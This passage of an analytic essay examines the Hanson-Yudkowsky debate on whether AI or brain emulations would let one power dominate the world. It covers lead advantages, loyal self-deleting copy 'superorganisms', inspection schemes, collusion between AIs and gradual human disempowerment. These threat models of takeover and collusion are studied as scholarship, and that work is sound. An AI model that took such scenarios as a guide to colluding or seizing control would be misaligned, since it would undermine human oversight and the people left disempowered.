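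But big firms are inefficient partly because their managers know too little about what distant branches need, and a merged AI could have the same problem even without selfishness. Checking source code may also be difficult. Assadi's example of the disarmament contest showed that a program can pass inspection and still hide a cheat. Yudkowsky himself argued in 2008 that AIs would be too different to share what they had learned, which should also make it hard for them to read each other's code. He conceded that translation would be less of an obstacle for superintelligent systems, so a merger seems more likely late in AI development than early.

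AIs could collude without merging. A few of them might agree to keep out newcomers and divide up the world's resources while remaining rivals in other ways. In 2023 Hanson argued that people would do fine even if some AI ventures suffered something like a coup, as long as each venture was only a small part of the world. His argument would offer little reassurance if the largest ventures acted together.

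### What would settle the disagreement

Hanson and Yudkowsky disagree about several things that people could measure, at least roughly:

- **How much AI speeds up AI research.** Yudkowsky needs each gain in ability to produce a larger one soon afterwards, even as the easy improvements run out. Hanson expects other limits, such as experiments and hardware, to absorb most of the gain.
- **How much of a project's progress comes from its own AI.** A project that still relies on outsiders' chips, data and published research has not reached Bostrom's crossover, and its suppliers can help its rivals too.
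- **How widely one improvement helps.** A single change that made an AI better at nearly everything would count against Hanson's picture of thousands of separate parts.
- **How quickly rivals catch up, compared with how quickly the leader improves.** A delay of six months means little if ability doubles every five years, but a great deal if it doubles every week.
- **Whether brain research helps AI before it produces ems.** If it does, Hanson's competing clans might never get started, even if many AI projects remained in the race.

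## How emulations might come under one ruler

Ems could lead to a single ruler even without an AI that improves its own mind. They make an economy grow so fast that whoever has them first gains a great deal from each month of lead. A government could also staff its army and police with copies of one trusted person. Hanson allows for some of this in *The Age of Em*.

### Before the em world settles

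In *Variations*, Hanson acknowledges that he has mostly treated the em era as stable and unchanging. He waits until near the end of the book to discuss the em transition, the few years in which ems go from first working copies to doing most paid work. That transition might not lead to a settled world. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk on joint work with Carl Shulman, Salamon said that brain emulation is not a stable resting point.

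If one ruler does emerge, it will most likely be during the transition. In a settled em world, every city has ems and can watch its neighbours. During the transition, one group may have ems when nobody else does, and nobody has yet written the laws and treaties that might restrain it.The size of the first em city's advantage depends on how fast the economy doubles. Suppose two cities are equally large, and one gets ems some months before the other. By the time the second city gets them, the first is larger by a factor of

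2^(lead / doubling time).

From then on both cities grow at the same pace, so the ratio of their sizes stays the same. If output doubles every 15 years, as it does now, a six-month lead makes the leader about 2% larger. If output doubles every month, the same lead amounts to six doublings and makes the leader 64 times as large.

| Doubling time | One-month lead | Six-month lead | One-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
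| 15 years | 0.4% larger | 2% larger | 5% larger |
| One year | 6% larger | 41% larger | Twice as large |
| One month | Twice as large | 64 times as large | 4,096 times as large |

Hanson's estimate that the em economy would double every month therefore makes his forecast of many powers harder to defend. If an automated economy doubled about once a year, as some later estimates suggest, a six-month lead would be valuable but probably not enough to conquer anyone.

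The formula compares the leader with one rival of the same original size, so the leader's share of world output also depends on its starting share. If everyone else's output stayed constant, a firm that began with a thousandth of world output and grew 64-fold would end up with about 6% of the total. A country that began with 15% and grew by the same factor would end up with about 92%.

The formula also assumes that both sides grow equally fast, that they don't trade, and that the rival can't copy the leader's design. If the second city doubled every 24 days and the leader every 30, the second city would catch up in about two years, roughly the length of Hanson's em era. If it doubled only every 36 days, it would fall further behind, and after a year with ems it would be 1/256 the leader's size.

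Trade lets the rival grow while it waits for ems of its own. For example, if the two start at the same size and the leader sells em labour that lets the rival double every two months, then after six months the leader might be 64 times its original size but only eight times as large as the rival. If refusing to trade slows the leader's own doubling time to six weeks but keeps the rival from growing, the leader is only 16 times its original size but also 16 times as large as the rival. A government that wanted to rule might therefore refuse trade that a profit-seeking firm would accept.

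Theft can shorten the lead even more. If a rival steals the design after a month, the leader is only twice as large instead of 64 times as large. But theft can also help the leader, because a group that broke into other people's data centres could fill them with its own ems without waiting for factories to build more computers. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, concluded that ems would be comparatively safe if owners could protect their computing time, and more likely to destabilise world politics if thieves could easily take it. They tentatively favoured open research, which would give many groups the design from the start, but thought openness might be more dangerous if computers were impossible to secure.

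Eckersley and Sandberg also thought it would be safer for ems to arrive sooner, because slower computers would make their effects more gradual. The first ems would then be very expensive. In the 2008 debate, the economist James Miller imagined a group spending $300 million to rent about $3 billion worth of hardware for a thousand hours, just to prove it could run one em. Everyone else would have years of warning, which should shorten the leader's head start because many projects could begin at once. But Miller also expected governments to spend trillions of dollars, and he feared that the American and Chinese militaries would each take huge risks to win a race that both would prefer to run slowly.

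A short lead can also give fast emulations a lot of extra time to think. Yudkowsky pointed out that uploads running 10,000 times as fast as humans would experience nearly a year in 50 minutes, so a group that found an improvement 50 minutes before anyone else could use that year to look for more. He was imagining manufacturing so fast that the group could build its inventions almost at once. With ordinary factories, it would gain better software and plans, but hardly any new hardware.

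Shulman thought that any American or Chinese president who understood ems would nationalise a firm about to release them. The government could then scan only able and loyal people, test their copies exhaustively, and give them control of military robots and surveillance. Hanson told him this sounded like a paranoid rant. He argued that ems, unlike nuclear weapons, which are good only for war, are a cheaper way to get work done, and he expected firms and nations to adopt them as they adopt other cheap technologies. He also warned that a total war exists as soon as any substantial group believes it does, so careless talk of total war could help start one.

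Hanson added that governments tend to overestimate the advantage of being first, and that they have wasted a lot of money on technology races as a result. That seems right for an economy like today's, which grows 2% in six months. But governments that put the same value on being first could be roughly correct in an economy that doubles every month.

### Copies that end themselves for the group

Even a large lead in output wouldn't be enough for one group to rule the world. A ruler needs soldiers, police and officials, and throughout history these people have had their own interests. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that ems could largely remove this obstacle by forming superorganisms, groups of related ems whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. These members would accept deletion as a routine part of their work,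 whereas ordinary soldiers may risk their lives but mostly hope to survive.

Shulman thought this willingness would make them very productive. An em's owner could save its state regularly, find the moment when it was most alert, and start every short task with a fresh copy from that moment. He guessed this might raise output severalfold on tasks of less than an hour. A superorganism could also teach a million copies in different ways, keep the best and delete the rest, which ems who cared about their own survival would oppose.

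The same method could keep copies loyal. Before using an em, the group could put copies of it through staged temptations and inspect the software directly. It could then make any number of copies from the version that passed, and soon replace each one with a fresh copy, before new experiences changed its aims. People today can test a recruit's loyalty, but they can't reset him to the state he was in when he passed.

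Some people might already be willing to live this way. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that the person dies. This is only weak evidence, because the question was about one person continuing in a new body, not a copy dying so that other copies can live. But a superorganism doesn't need most people to agree, because a few willing people could supply billions of copies, as with Hanson's contract lawyers.

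Competition could then spread these groups. When wages are close to the cost of hardware, even a slightly more productive group can outbid others for the computers they all need to exist. A country that banned superorganisms would risk falling behind one that allowed them. To use invented numbers, if a country with a fifth of world output doubled its output every four weeks while the rest of the world doubled every five, it would have about 60% of the total after a year.

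Shulman imagines a war between a superorganism and a society of ems who care about their own survival. Either side could destroy the other by striking first, but retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's population. Striking first would be a terrible gamble for the ordinary ems. The superorganism would also lose 90% of its members, but it could replace them as soon as it had new hardware. At Hanson's rate of growth, it would regain its original size in a little over three months, so the threat of retaliation might not deter it.

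This example works best with only two powers. With five, the attacker would spend some weeks at a tenth of its strength while three undamaged rivals decided how to respond. Hanson also expects ems to fear war's destruction even though they need not fear death. A superorganism that cared about its aims would presumably want to protect the factories and power stations it needed to achieve them.

In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that evolution and human organisations have produced strong loyalty mostly on small scales. The cells of one animal share aims much more than the members of a species do, and members of a team share them more than citizens of a nation do. He thinks this is because shared values are hard to maintain. As the parts of a large system adapt to different conditions, their values may change too, and finding and removing the differences can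 take a lot of resources. Even creatures with identical values can coordinate badly if, for example, they don't know what the others are doing.

He also saw a problem with starting again from the same saved copy. If one copy of an em spends a year learning to run a power station and another spends it studying contract law, they are no longer the same, and there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned. The copy that does best on average may be much worse at each job than a specialist. A group that kept returning to one copy would therefore lose many of its improvements. It could keep a separate saved copy for each trade, but those copies would have had different lives, so their values might differ too.

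This is a good reason to doubt that a whole economy would become one superorganism, but a ruler wouldn't need that to happen. Guards and inspectors could work from the same few saved copies for months while engineers and lawyers elsewhere changed freely. A slightly out-of-date guard might still be good enough, especially if the people he guarded against were unarmed.

Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade could supply most of the gains more cheaply. Without being devoted to anybody, a new em could agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer pay for its hardware. But in the same post he says that ems would need somebody to enforce property rights against theft and enslavement by other clans. The enforcer would have the kind of force that Shulman was worried about.

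Heavy policing would still take a lot of hardware. Shulman suggested that a state might assign one loyal copy to watch each of its other residents. If the watchers ran as fast as the people they watched, they would take half the hardware. If growth came only from the other half, a city would double every two months while its rivals doubled every month. After a year, it would be 1/64 the size of a rival that started out equal. Only a power with no serious rivals could keep this up for long. The copies in an army would also share the same weaknesses, so an enemy who stole one could test lies and threats on it until he found one that worked on all the others.

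Shulman thought superorganisms would change the balance between two dangers Bostrom had described: a takeover by an em with bad values, and unrestrained competition that gradually removes what people value. Loyal copies would make a takeover easier, but would also make competition easier to limit. Shulman hoped people would choose and test the first ems carefully, so that any world government those ems later formed would have values humans could accept.

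### Rulers, coalitions and wars in Hanson's own account

In the book's chapter on politics, Hanson gives three reasons why strong rulers are more feasible among ems, none of which depends on Shulman's superorganisms. Leaders can run faster than the people they govern, they can put spurs (short-lived copies of themselves) in posts that require a lot of trust, and they can use safes to reassure suspicious citizens. For example, an em dictator could appoint a copy of himself who will end in an hour as security chief, instead of relying on someone who may want to replace him, as dictators must today.

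The same em could later be restarted from the same saved copy, so a government of spurs would look quite like Shulman's superorganism. The motives differ, though, because a spur's original continues after the spur ends, while in Shulman's war 90% of the members disappear and the survivors may be distant relatives.

Elections might not help much. Hanson thinks one vote per em would work badly, presumably because a clan could make more voters. It could run a million ems at a thousandth of human speed for the price of a thousand at human speed. Weighting votes by speed would remove this advantage, but the authorities would have to monitor ems intrusively to check their speeds. Weighting would also tie votes closely to spending on hardware, which would favour the richest clans.

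Hanson expects shifting coalitions of clans to dominate the politics of many firms and cities. Lobbying and changes of coalition would both be costly, but as long as the coalitions keep shifting, nobody wins permanently. If clans A, B and C each have a third of the votes, A and B can divide everything equally between themselves. C can then offer A 60% to change sides, after which B can offer C more than 40%. The bargaining stops only if two clans disarm or outlaw the third while in power.

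Hanson expects ems to try to prevent this with strong measures against clan nepotism and many policies to curb clan coalitions. A city could, for example, limit each clan to a tenth of the posts in its police. Such limits should help while several clans are watching, and the dominance of the top few clans would probably grow only slowly. The limits are less useful against a coalition that already controls the police and the courts.

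Loyalty to teams is a better safeguard. In Hanson's account, many ems are copied together with their whole team, socialise mostly within it, and retire or end with it. New teams quickly develop their own cultures, and most ems identify more with their job and associates than with their clan. A John who works beside a George and a Mary may rarely meet another John, and Hanson suggests that clans bond better when their members avoid meeting. If the Johns tried to seize a city, many of them would have to betray the colleagues they had spent their lives with.

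In the 2008 debate, Hanson had made a similar point by asking whether Shulman had ever watched twins fight. He also expected firms to scan people who were sane and productive, not people who were "pathologically loyal". But twins have usually had decades of different experiences, and team loyalty takes time to develop. A spur that starts work at noon and ends at one o'clock would have little time for either. Hanson's replies are more convincing for long-lived workers than for the guards and inspectors a ruler would need most.

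War could reduce the number of powers even if every clan stayed divided. Ems crowded into a few huge cities would be very vulnerable in the big wars that Hanson expects. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* points out that a few large bombs could knock out all of them. Ems can save an archive copy of themselves every five subjective minutes, so many minds might survive in distant storage. But somebody would have to run them again, and that might be the winning side.

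*Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, by the economists David Levine and Salvatore Modica, models the effects of repeated wars on a group of states. In the model, stronger states have an advantage in conflict, and one of them tends to dominate when outsiders have little influence. An em world concentrated in a few cities on one planet would have few outsiders. The model is not about ems, and it doesn't predict that the winner rules forever. Levine and Modica think the groups most likely to overthrow a dominant state are fanatical ones that care only about power. A superorganism might be such a group, so the fall of one ruler could bring in another.

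### Why rivals might refuse to unite

Many powers might still remain because nobody can hold a future dictator to his promises. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that two cities expect to get 40 each if they stay apart, because they spend so much guarding against each other. They would have 100 in total if they united under one ruler. The first city offers to rule and promises the second city half, or 50. Once the second city has given up its army, no court can make the ruler keep that promise. If a broken promise would leave it with nothing, the second city should accept only if it thinks the ruler is more than 80% likely to keep his word.

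Both cities may therefore prefer to keep some power, even though this wastes a fifth of what they could have. A similar problem could make it harder for a project to finance a takeover. In the 2008 debate, Shulman noted that a firm planning a takeover could promise its lenders enormous interest, but they would have to trust it to pay them after it won. Lenders who understood the plan would have good reason to refuse, though a government could fund the project through taxes.

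Ems could make such promises somewhat more believable. The other city could use a safe to learn what a future ruler intends today, but not what he will want after a thousand subjective years in power. Both cities could instead choose a ruler they had tested and agree to restore him every month from the same saved copy. But his own staff could stop restoring him, and if the other city could force them to continue, it would have kept part of its power.

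Shulman suggested that the clans in a ruling coalition share enforcement from the start. Each would put its own copies into joint inspection teams, protected by software whose code anyone could read. Team members would all see the same information, and each could raise the alarm independently. Inspectors' messages would be short and public, so that they couldn't contain hidden codes. Regularly resetting the inspectors to saved copies would stop them from carrying military secrets home. He thought many superorganisms could join such a system until it covered the world.

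The clans would have to trust the software, and the system would still face the difficulties of global coordination that Hanson stresses. But no clan would have to hand all its power to another. If the teams could stop any clan from breaking away, the result would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, even though no one clan ruled. Distrust of a future dictator therefore makes a voluntary dictatorship unlikely, but it is a weaker argument against a world government that several clans run together.

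The argument also matters less if the weaker side expects to lose anyway. In the example, a city that expected only 10 from staying independent would accept a ruler it thought had a 25% chance of keeping his promise. A leader 64 times as large as its rivals might not need their consent. Today, a dictator who conquers a country still depends on generals and police who could turn against him, so he has to keep some of his promises. A ruler who could fill those posts with his own short-lived copies would have much less reason to keep his promises.

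## The objection that nobody can stop the competition

Some of Hanson's critics accept that power in an em world could stay divided, but see that division as the problem. If nobody can overrule the clans, firms and cities, nobody can stop them from giving up whatever costs more than it earns, which might include play, friendship and perhaps consciousness. Biological humans would earn almost nothing, so they would have to rely on others to respect their property.

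### What competition might remove

In *The Future of Human Evolution*, Bostrom (2004) thought that evolution's record of producing richer and richer forms of life was poor evidence that it would continue to do so. He used the term "Panglossian view" for the common assumption that this past success will continue. If life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, only the remaining planets would have creatures able to look back on their history, and all of them would see a long run of success.

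He described two futures in which technology keeps advancing while the things people care about disappear. In the first, ems start renting mental skills instead of keeping their own. An em who rarely does arithmetic rents a module from another mind when she does her accounts. Later she rents a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally one that scans her goals and makes her decisions. An em who preferred to do all her own thinking might enjoy it, as some people enjoy knitting their own cardigans, but she would be less efficient than her rivals.

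After enough of this, the economy could consist of specialised modules and huge assemblies of them, with no conscious mind anywhere. Bostrom pointed out that people don't usually think a multinational company, however complicated, feels anything beyond what its staff feel. He later called such a society "a Disneyland without children" in *Superintelligence*.

In the second future, minds stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work. People joke, dance and play games partly because these habits helped their ancestors survive or find mates. A good joke can signal a quick mind, as a peacock's tail signals health. Bostrom doubted that signaling would keep such habits alive among ems, who don't need mates to reproduce and could hire an auditor to inspect their minds and certify their abilities. Hanson's ems might not even need the auditor, since an employer who has already hired a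 million copies of the same em would learn little about the next copy from its jokes.

Bostrom thought nobody had a strong reason to believe that competition would lead to either future, or that it wouldn't. He was more confident that if competition would otherwise lead there, only a singleton could prevent it. A single city could tax outsourced thinking and subsidise minds that still enjoy themselves, but it would then grow more slowly than its neighbours. If a city that doubled every 33 days started out the same size as a rival that doubled every 30 days, it would be about a fifth of the rival's size after two years.

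A city that size might still be a pleasant place to live. But Bostrom doubted that its rivals would leave it alone in the long run. Even if they did, he thought the outcome would be a disaster, because the rivals would use up matter and energy that could have supported better lives. He also didn't think people who value fun could solve the problem by paying for it themselves. They might be robbed, or their values might change over time. And if a million people want there to be happy minds in the distant future, each may leave it to the others to pay.

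Bostrom claims that only a singleton could help, but he counts a stable alliance of leading powers as a singleton, so the strong agreements between rivals that Assadi describes would probably qualify. The exception is Assadi's case in which defence is much easier than attack. A well-defended city could then keep its holidays without any world authority, although it could not control how others used the rest of the planet. Bostrom also acknowledges the danger that an oppressive singleton might be permanent.

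Hanson agrees that, without strong regulation by a government spanning the universe, our distant descendants will live near subsistence and behave in whatever ways help them compete. But he is more hopeful about what our descendants would be like, at least in the em era.

### How far engineers could trim a mind

Bostrom's first future requires engineers to take minds apart and connect the parts to parts of other minds, which Hanson assumes nobody can do in the em era. Bostrom allowed that abilities might work best in bundles about the size of a human mind, because a language module might have to fit the particular mind that uses it, but he saw no good reason to be confident of this. The human design suits the limits of biological brains, and computers have different limits.

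The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander thought much cruder methods would be enough. His 2016 *Book review* of *The Age of Em* starts from Hanson's suggestion that ems might use small mental adjustments to suppress sexual desire, and points out that a high enough dose of an antidepressant already does this. A stimulant might come next, acting only on the parts of the brain needed for concentration, with no body to suffer side effects. An employer might also control an em's reward centre, which makes some things feel worth doing, so that the em would want only to do its task. Firms could try each change on thousands of copies and restore a saved version of any that went wrong. Alexander expected firms to drug and cut down ems until they were "effectively inhuman".

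In *Alexander on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson replied that Alexander underrated how useful the parts of a human mind are. Those parts exist because they helped our ancestors compete, so repairing and reusing them makes more sense than throwing most of them out. Workers who take breaks get more done, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated they are. Mind wandering takes time from the current task but helps people find hidden problems and opportunities. People who attend only to immediate tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex can help build them.

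Hanson used Alexander himself as an example. Alexander is a psychiatrist with a demanding full-time job who also writes long, careful essays, the sort of person people in an em economy would want to copy. Hanson doubted that drugs that made him forget sex and concentrate harder would make him much more productive overall.

This evidence comes from people who have to cope with their own fatigue, which most em workers would not have to do. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson reports that mental fatigue cuts performance by about 0.1% a minute and that rest restores it at about 1% a minute, so people need breaks for roughly a tenth of the working day. But a spur that works for an hour and then ends loses only about 6% of its performance, and a fresh copy can take over, so the spur never needs a break. It also has little use for friendships at work and little time to notice anything beyond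 its task.

Hanson's reply is more convincing for the em who sends out the spurs, because she has to learn, plan and choose jobs. A clan might therefore leave its long-lived members mostly unchanged and drug its spurs heavily. Hanson could then be right about the long-lived ems, who remember their lives, while Alexander is right about most of the hours that ems live through, since spurs do most of the work.

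Researchers would have a strong incentive to find out. A reader of Hanson's post pointed out that an em able to do the same work with 10% less processing power could take over a whole industry, and that its designers could charge a share of its wages. If an hour of hardware costs $1 and an hour's work pays $1.10, such an em would make a profit of 20 cents an hour instead of 10. The research would also be fast, since a year-long trial on kilo-ems could start in the evening and finish by morning.

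But a stimulant doesn't save any hardware, because the computer still has to model every cell, so it is useful only if the em works better. To save hardware, engineers would have to simplify the brain or leave parts of it out, which is closer to what Hanson assumes they can't do. A drugged em would presumably still be conscious, so Alexander's methods don't by themselves produce a world without minds. They could produce a world of nothing but work, though perhaps quite a happy one if the reward centres were set high.

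Hanson's post doesn't address reward centres, the hardest of Alexander's examples for him to answer. Breaks and daydreams may improve an em's work enough to justify the time they take, but an employer could allow both and still alter the em's reward centres so that it couldn't want another kind of life. If this made workers much more productive, a clan might choose it for its own members, without being forced, to avoid losing their jobs to a rival.

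### An economy with nobody left to benefit

Alexander called the end point an ascended economy, an idea he took loosely from the writer Nick Land. He imagined a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor wants to improve the world, its workers want to support their families, its chief executive wants a yacht, and a mother buys one of the cars to take her child to football practice. The company then replaces the inventor with an algorithm, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software, and each change raises its profits. An automated fund buys its shares, and other automated companies become its customers. An economy like this could build mines, railways and factories forever without improving anyone's life.

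In *Ascended Economy?*, a follow-up on his blog Slate Star Codex, Alexander doubted the last step. One company could make mining robots out of steel while another used them to produce steel, and the two could go on trading even if nobody else wanted either product. But somebody has to pay to start such a loop. The first companies sell to humans, and the next sell to companies that sell to humans. Humans also own the first companies, so he thought the ownership of later ones would eventually trace back to human shareholders.

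Alexander could see how an economy might accidentally drift away from what humans want. Two pricing programs once raised the price of a book about fly genetics to more than $20 million without anyone intending it. If every layer of companies served the layer below slightly badly, the hundredth layer might be doing something that no human wanted. Software whose only aim was to raise shareholder value might harm the shareholders, since keeping them alive would not be part of that aim. He didn't expect this drift to happen, because he thought a superintelligent AI would probably appear before anyone could build a whole economy around such software.

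In Hanson's version, ems are customers and owners as well as workers. They pay for their own hardware, enjoy virtual entertainment and save for retirement, so somebody benefits as long as ems are conscious and can enjoy things. So it matters a lot how far engineers could trim a mind. Hanson's method isn't much help with that question, because he defines ems by their behaviour. If ems stopped feeling anything but behaved as before, every wage and price in his analysis would stay the same.

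### Whether humans would keep their property

Alexander conceded that humans could probably live well off their investments, at least for a while. Hanson argues for this by comparing humans to retirees. In *Retiring Humans*, another post on Overcoming Bias, he described giving a talk to about 70 retired people, who quickly appreciated the comparison. Many of them still thought that only empathy, not any economic reason, stops younger people from killing them and taking what they own.

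The comparison isn't exact. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson grants that workers today expect to retire, while ems don't expect to become human, so his argument relies on retired ems being vulnerable in similar ways. A reader of his post about the talk replied that the difference between humans and robots would be easy to coordinate around. If ems agreed to rob everyone with a biological brain, retired ems would know they weren't targets.

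The same problem came up in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), an interview about AIs that own property. Assadi pointed out that 49 American states could amend the constitution and divide up everything in Alaska, which is worth about a trillion dollars. They don't, partly because each state would wonder whether it was next. His interviewer, Daniel Filan, replied that people in other states are in much the same position as Alaskans, whereas productive AIs could rob only the owners who contribute nothing. Assadi answered that those AIs will be obsolete one day too, and by then they will have set a precedent for robbing the unproductive.

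This answer suits ems quite well. In Hanson's account, a long-lived em works for perhaps a subjective century and then has to retire to a slower speed. A kilo-em lives through that century in about five weeks of real time, so an official who let others rob slow, idle owners could soon be a slow, idle owner herself. But she has much less to fear if the robbers' excuse is that the owners are human.

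Assadi also mentioned Soviet Russia, where industrial output fell by 80% after the Bolsheviks confiscated almost all the land and factories. This is strong evidence that a country suffers when nobody's property is safe, but weaker evidence about robbing one small group that produces nothing, because the whole economy ran on what the Bolsheviks took.

Humans might be safer because they would hardly be worth robbing. In the earlier example, where total wealth doubles every month and human wealth every two months, humans own 1/4,096 of everything after two years. The em economy would grow by that much in about 15 minutes, so seizing that share would hardly justify putting the banks and courts at risk. But after two months, humans would still own half. Caplan's calculation gave every em generation the same small chance of seizing human wealth, but the temptation should be far greater at the start.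 Humans would presumably also be better able to defend themselves then, while they still ran most of the police and armies.

Ems could also take human property by legal means. Bostrom suggested that the more powerful side might influence governments to pass laws in its favour. A legislature of kilo-ems could debate a new tax for most of a subjective year while the human owners slept.

Land could cause particular trouble because nobody can make more of it. Hanson told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that ems would leave the land outside their cities to humans, "at least for a while". If their energy use doubled every month, they would want human farmland for solar panels well before the end of the em era, and they might outbid everyone else for it. If the prices of land and food doubled every month while a person's investments doubled every two months, then after six months she would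 be eight times as rich but her food would cost 64 times as much. Humans who owned farmland would do very well, but those with small savings might starve even though nobody had stolen anything from them.

### Losing influence without losing property

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of their institutions without anybody breaking a law. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, so both have had to give people some of what they want. In the United States, labour receives about 60% of national output, and consumer spending is about 70% of it. The paper's main claim is that this dependence may do more than voting or boycotts to keep institutions serving people, and the dependence would end if machines did the work.

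The best evidence for this comes from rentier states, whose governments live mainly off income from oil or similar sources. A government that doesn't need taxes can ignore many of its citizens and spend its oil income on keeping the elite and the army loyal. The comparison is imperfect because even an oil state needs human soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues think AI would remove that need too, because automated police and weapons would not refuse orders.

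They also argue that losing one kind of influence would lead to losing others. People who lost their wages might ask the state for support, but they would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the profit on lobbying. A country that kept its human workers would fall behind the others, much as Bostrom expected of a city that subsidised fun.

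Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which humans grow richer while their influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to meet basic needs. Hanson forecasts something like relative disempowerment for humans with investments. This could become absolute disempowerment if humans no longer had enough influence to defend what they owned.

Ems would change this argument because an em state would still depend on workers and soldiers with human minds, who could strike or refuse orders. The state would therefore have to give ems some of what they wanted. Biological humans would lose their leverage, but their em descendants would keep some, unless a ruler could fill every important post with loyal, short-lived copies. How comforting this is depends largely on whether one thinks of ems as people.

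In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that such gradual scenarios show a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. They describe many ways one harm can worsen another but leave out the political movements and conflicts that might slow the process. Jedlička adds that people would react to what they expected from AI, perhaps long before it arrived, as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. The objection is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss protest but expect AI surveillance to make it less effective.

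In Hanson's scenario, the outcome of such resistance would depend on how much warning people had. If people saw ems coming, they could organise while humans still did the work and held the weapons. If ems came as a surprise, they might take most jobs within a few years, and a strike by human workers would soon make no difference. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a struggle, but humans could lose it and then might lose their property much sooner than in a peaceful transition.

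### Judging em lives

Hanson thinks most ems would find their lives worth living. They would be free of intense hunger and physical illness, they would work and play in beautiful virtual places, and they would mostly be copies of people who love their jobs. They would also remember agreeing to the purpose they were made for. In his reply to Alexander, he added that many of the people we most admire today are workaholics, so he couldn't believe that most of us would find no value in ems like them.

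Some of this disagreement is about facts. Experiments could show whether drugged spurs do more work than ordinary ones, and events would show whether ems respect human property. But Hanson and Alexander might still disagree even if they knew all the answers. Alexander granted that ems might be really happy working eighteen hours a day all their lives, because the economy would have selected people who feel that way. He compared this to *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a comfortable society that most readers find horrible.

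They could also disagree about what to count, and no experiment could show who was right. Hanson's plumber remembers an easy life with a two-hour working day, but he and his copies together spend 99% of their time on plumbing. Nearly all ems have a pleasant life if what matters is the life each one remembers, but the em world consists almost entirely of work if every hour lived counts equally.

The ems' own opinion would not settle the matter, because the economy would favour ems who approved of it. Hanson could say something similar about his readers, whose values also come from their era. Earlier generations would have hated much about modern life, but few people today see that as a reason to give it up. He therefore advises anyone who dislikes the em world to look at it first "from the point of view of its typical residents" and to hear what they would criticise about ours.

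That is sensible advice, but it can't mean we should accept whatever our descendants come to value. Alexander recalls a science fiction story about an otherwise ordinary space-age future in which rape is legal, and few people would accept that just because the characters do. Alexander admits that his own values are provincial and arbitrary, but he wants to defend them anyway. Hanson doesn't say this is wrong, and in the book he allows that readers who reject the em future may be staying true to their core values.

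Hanson's defence of em lives also covers only the early em era. He told Alexander that he wasn't offering any long-term assurances, while Bostrom was worried mainly about the long term. They could both be right if ems have lives worth living throughout the em era, but their successors then compete until nobody is left to enjoy the result.

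## Evidence since 2008 on whether leaders pull away

Hanson and Yudkowsky could not test their main claims in 2008, because no AI could yet do much research on its own. They also made smaller predictions about how AI would develop, and events have since tested some of them. By late 2026 there were also direct measurements of how far the leading AI developers were ahead of the rest and how much of their research AI did for them.

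### How the 2008 predictions turned out

In 2023 a reviewer went through nearly 700 pages of the debate, from the first blog posts of 2008 to Yudkowsky's paper of 2013, and picked out predictions that now had good evidence for or against them. For each one, the reviewer asked whether the following years would have been more surprising to someone who believed Hanson or to someone who believed Yudkowsky.

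| Question | Hanson expected | Yudkowsky expected | Who did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would Cyc's hand-entered knowledge be useful to AI? | Probably | Hardly at all | Yudkowsky |
| Would ems or other AI come first? | Ems, by a small margin | Other AI | Yudkowsky, so far |
| Could AIs share what they had learned? | Yes, as designs became more alike | Only with great difficulty | Hanson |
| Would better methods spread between projects? | Yes | Mostly not | Hanson |
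| How much would hardware matter? | A lot | Much less than better algorithms | Hanson |
| Would AI need what people already know? | Yes | A good design could skip much of it | Unclear |
| Would progress need many insights? | Very many, mostly small | About ten, or fewer | Unclear |

The reviewer thought Hanson had done a little better overall, but could see a case for anything from a draw to a clear win for him.

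The evidence on hardware matters most to the question of control. Yudkowsky had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even from 1996. In 2012 a program called AlexNet did unusually well at recognising images, largely because its developers ran it on graphics chips, which let them make it much bigger. Over the next eight years, the computing used to train AI systems doubled about every six months, a roughly 65,000-fold increase. A few clever people in a basement could not have paid for that, so the small project that Hanson thought so unlikely to win is now even less likely to. The argument is weaker against a rich company or a government.

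Some readers of the review disagreed about hardware. One suggested imagining that one group of researchers in 2008 received only modern chips and another only modern research papers. The group with the papers might have got a long way on the computers they had, while the other group would have had to discover how to use the chips. Another reader pointed out that finding a good model takes enormous computing power, but that a laptop can then run a fairly good one. The reviewer replied that such small models are much worse than the best ones and can't keep learning as people do.

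AI developers have found it easier to share methods than to share what their models have learned. Almost all leading systems now use the same basic design, the transformer, so an improvement to it can help with language, speech and pictures, and rivals can adopt it too. But readers objected that developers still train most new models from scratch. Developers can sometimes combine two networks by averaging their internal numbers, but generally only if the networks shared the early part of their training. Training one model on another's answers is easier. On balance this evidence favours Hanson, because a rival doesn't need to copy a leader's knowledge directly if it can copy the method and has the hardware to train its own model.

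The evidence on knowledge supports Hanson less well. He was right that AI would need a great deal of what people had already learned, but he had hoped that staff would type it in, and language models learned it from text instead. As a result, collecting knowledge, which was supposed to be one of the obstacles holding a leader back, took far less time than Cyc's history suggested.

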